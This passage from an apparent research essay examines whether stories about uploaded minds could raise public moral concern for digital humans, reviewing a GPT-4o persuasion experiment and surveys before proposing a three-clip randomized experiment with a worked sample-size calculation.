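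In the first row of ratings, digital humans also started about 40 points below chimpanzees. Participants had been told that digital humans would suffer exactly as people do, but they rated the capacity to suffer at only 53.7, so many evidently didn't believe the description. People who rated suffering higher also tended to rate harm higher, and intelligence mattered much less. Much of the indifference to digital humans may therefore come from doubt that they would feel anything, rather than from a belief that their feelings wouldn't count.

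It is less clear that GPT-4o succeeded by reducing this doubt. The researchers estimated how much of the effect on harm ratings came from changed beliefs about suffering, and reported 5.9 points for chimpanzees and 0.6 for digital humans. The first figure is larger than the total 3.7-point rise for chimpanzees, so the two figures may be swapped.

Some of the increase may be politeness. Participants had just spent four rounds with a program plainly designed to get them to raise one number, and then they saw that number again with an invitation to change it. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and the researchers think it probably explains some or much of the result. They tried to allow for it by comparing the two groups, but people who had discussed chimpanzees were under no pressure to change their minds about digital humans, so the comparison can't remove the effect. The researchers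 planned to question everyone again about a month later, which would at least show whether the new answers lasted.

GPT-4o also argued explicitly, which is almost the opposite of transportation. An explicit argument prompts people to object, while a good story gives them other things to think about. The experiment does suggest that opinions about digital people are still fairly easy to change, so a story might change them too. It also shows how chatbots could change them without fiction, although most chatbots aren't instructed to campaign for digital humans.

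### First among AIs, behind the chimpanzees

Brain copies ranked first in the AIMS survey, but that survey compared them only with other AIs. The GPT-4o experiment compared digital humans with living people and also asked about chimpanzees. Its starting score of 44.4 is consistent with the AIMS result because brain copies can rank above other AIs and still rank below living people.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the American public, cites earlier studies in which people generally gave AIs less moral consideration than almost anything else, including animals and the environment.

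The two questions also use different scales. AIMS asked how much concern people should show, on a five-point scale. Someone could choose 3 or 4 because harming a brain copy seems wrong, then give a digital human 40 out of 100 because harming a living person seems much worse. The AIMS question was also about a copy of a brain, which may sound more like a person than the simulation in the experiment, since that simulation needn't continue any particular person's life.

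Participants also disagreed more than the averages show. The standard deviation of the first harm rating was 36 points, so many people must have answered near each end of the scale. A story might have little effect on those who already regard digital humans as people and none on those who find the idea absurd, but still persuade some people in between.

### An experiment that would test the claim

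A proper test would randomly assign people to watch one of three clips of about 15 minutes each:

1. An upload does office work for a company that has killed him and keeps erasing his memory.
2. A living man does the same work for the same company, which has kidnapped him and drugs him every night to make him forget.
3. A neutral clip, such as a wildlife film without any suffering in it.

Chanda's looped workday would suit the first clip because it takes place in what looks like an ordinary office. For the second clip, the researchers could change only the opening and a few lines of dialogue, keeping the same boss, desk and phone calls from the victim's mother.

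If the upload clip left viewers more concerned for uploads than the neutral group, the story would have had an effect. Comparing it with the human clip would help explain why. If both clips raised concern equally, any story about a cruel employer might have the same effect, even one without uploads. If only the upload clip raised concern, viewers would have learned something about uploads in particular.

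The human clip could even work better. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, 14 people watched videos in a brain scanner and showed more concern for a human who appeared to be abused than for an abused robot.

The questions should be about someone who isn't in the clip, or they will mainly measure pity for Chanda. For example, a company scans a dying accountant with her permission and runs the copy:

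- Does the company have to pay the copy for her work?
- May it put her to work if she agreed only to the scan?
- May it delete her when a newer copy would be cheaper?

Participants would answer each question on a scale from 0 to 100. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) used similar scales to ask, among other things, whether it would be wrong to force a robot mentally and physically indistinguishable from a human into decisions against its will, or to exploit it for personal gain. Questions about particular acts are less leading, because "exploit" already implies wrongdoing.

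Researchers could test the rival explanations by also asking participants how capable of suffering they think the copy is, whether they approve of uploading at all, and whether the same company should be allowed to treat a living temp this way. They should also ask about today's chatbots. Pauketat and Anthis found that people attribute more emotional capacity to future AIs than to present ones, so sympathy for a future uploaded accountant may not extend to a program participants already use.

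To reduce demand effects, the researchers could mix these questions with others about work, technology and animals, and present the clip as part of a separate study of television. They should also repeat the questions to everyone a month later, without showing the clip again or reminding people of their earlier answers. Any effect could grow or fade in that time, since Appel and Richter reported in 2007 that the persuasive effects of fiction grew with time.

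Even a clear result would only show how such a story can affect people who have agreed to watch it. It wouldn't show that *Pantheon* changed public opinion in 2022, when few people saw it. It would also be weak evidence about *SOMA*, because the player has to press the button rather than just watch.

### How many people it would need

Suppose the upload clip raises concern by 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small effect. If answers varied as much as they did in the GPT-4o experiment, that would be a rise of about 7 points out of 100, a little over half the increase that the chatbot produced.

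The difference between two group averages varies by chance. If each group has n people, the typical size of this variation, measured in standard deviations, is the square root of 2/n. A result counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times that size. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true effect has to be larger still, by another 0.84 times. The experiment therefore needs:

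0.2 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8² / 0.2² = 392

The study would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,200 for all three clips. If a fifth failed to return after a month, the researchers would need to start with about 490 per group. Correcting for the two main comparisons, the upload clip against each of the others, would raise the figure of 390 to about 475. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

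The researchers could save money by asking the same questions a week before showing the clip and adjusting for each person's first answers. If the two sets of answers correlated at 0.7, this would roughly halve the number of participants needed. But it would also give participants a week to work out what the study was about.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the smallest effects that some of the earlier experiments could have detected with 80% power, assuming groups were about equal where their exact sizes aren't known.

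| Experiment | People per group | What it measured | Smallest reliably detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "White Christmas" (Brandt) | About 34 | Views on cruelty to sentient AI and owning it | 0.7 standard deviations |
| *Robot and Frank* (Appel and colleagues) | 27 and 29 | Willingness to use a service robot | 0.7 |
| Science fiction television (Bisk) | About 110 | Moral imagination | 0.4 |
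| Reminders of films (Good Authority) | About 500 | Opposition to autonomous weapons | 0.2 |

The first three experiments could easily have missed an effect of 0.2. Only the experiment on autonomous weapons was large enough to make its finding of no overall effect fairly convincing, and its participants hadn't watched anything for the study.
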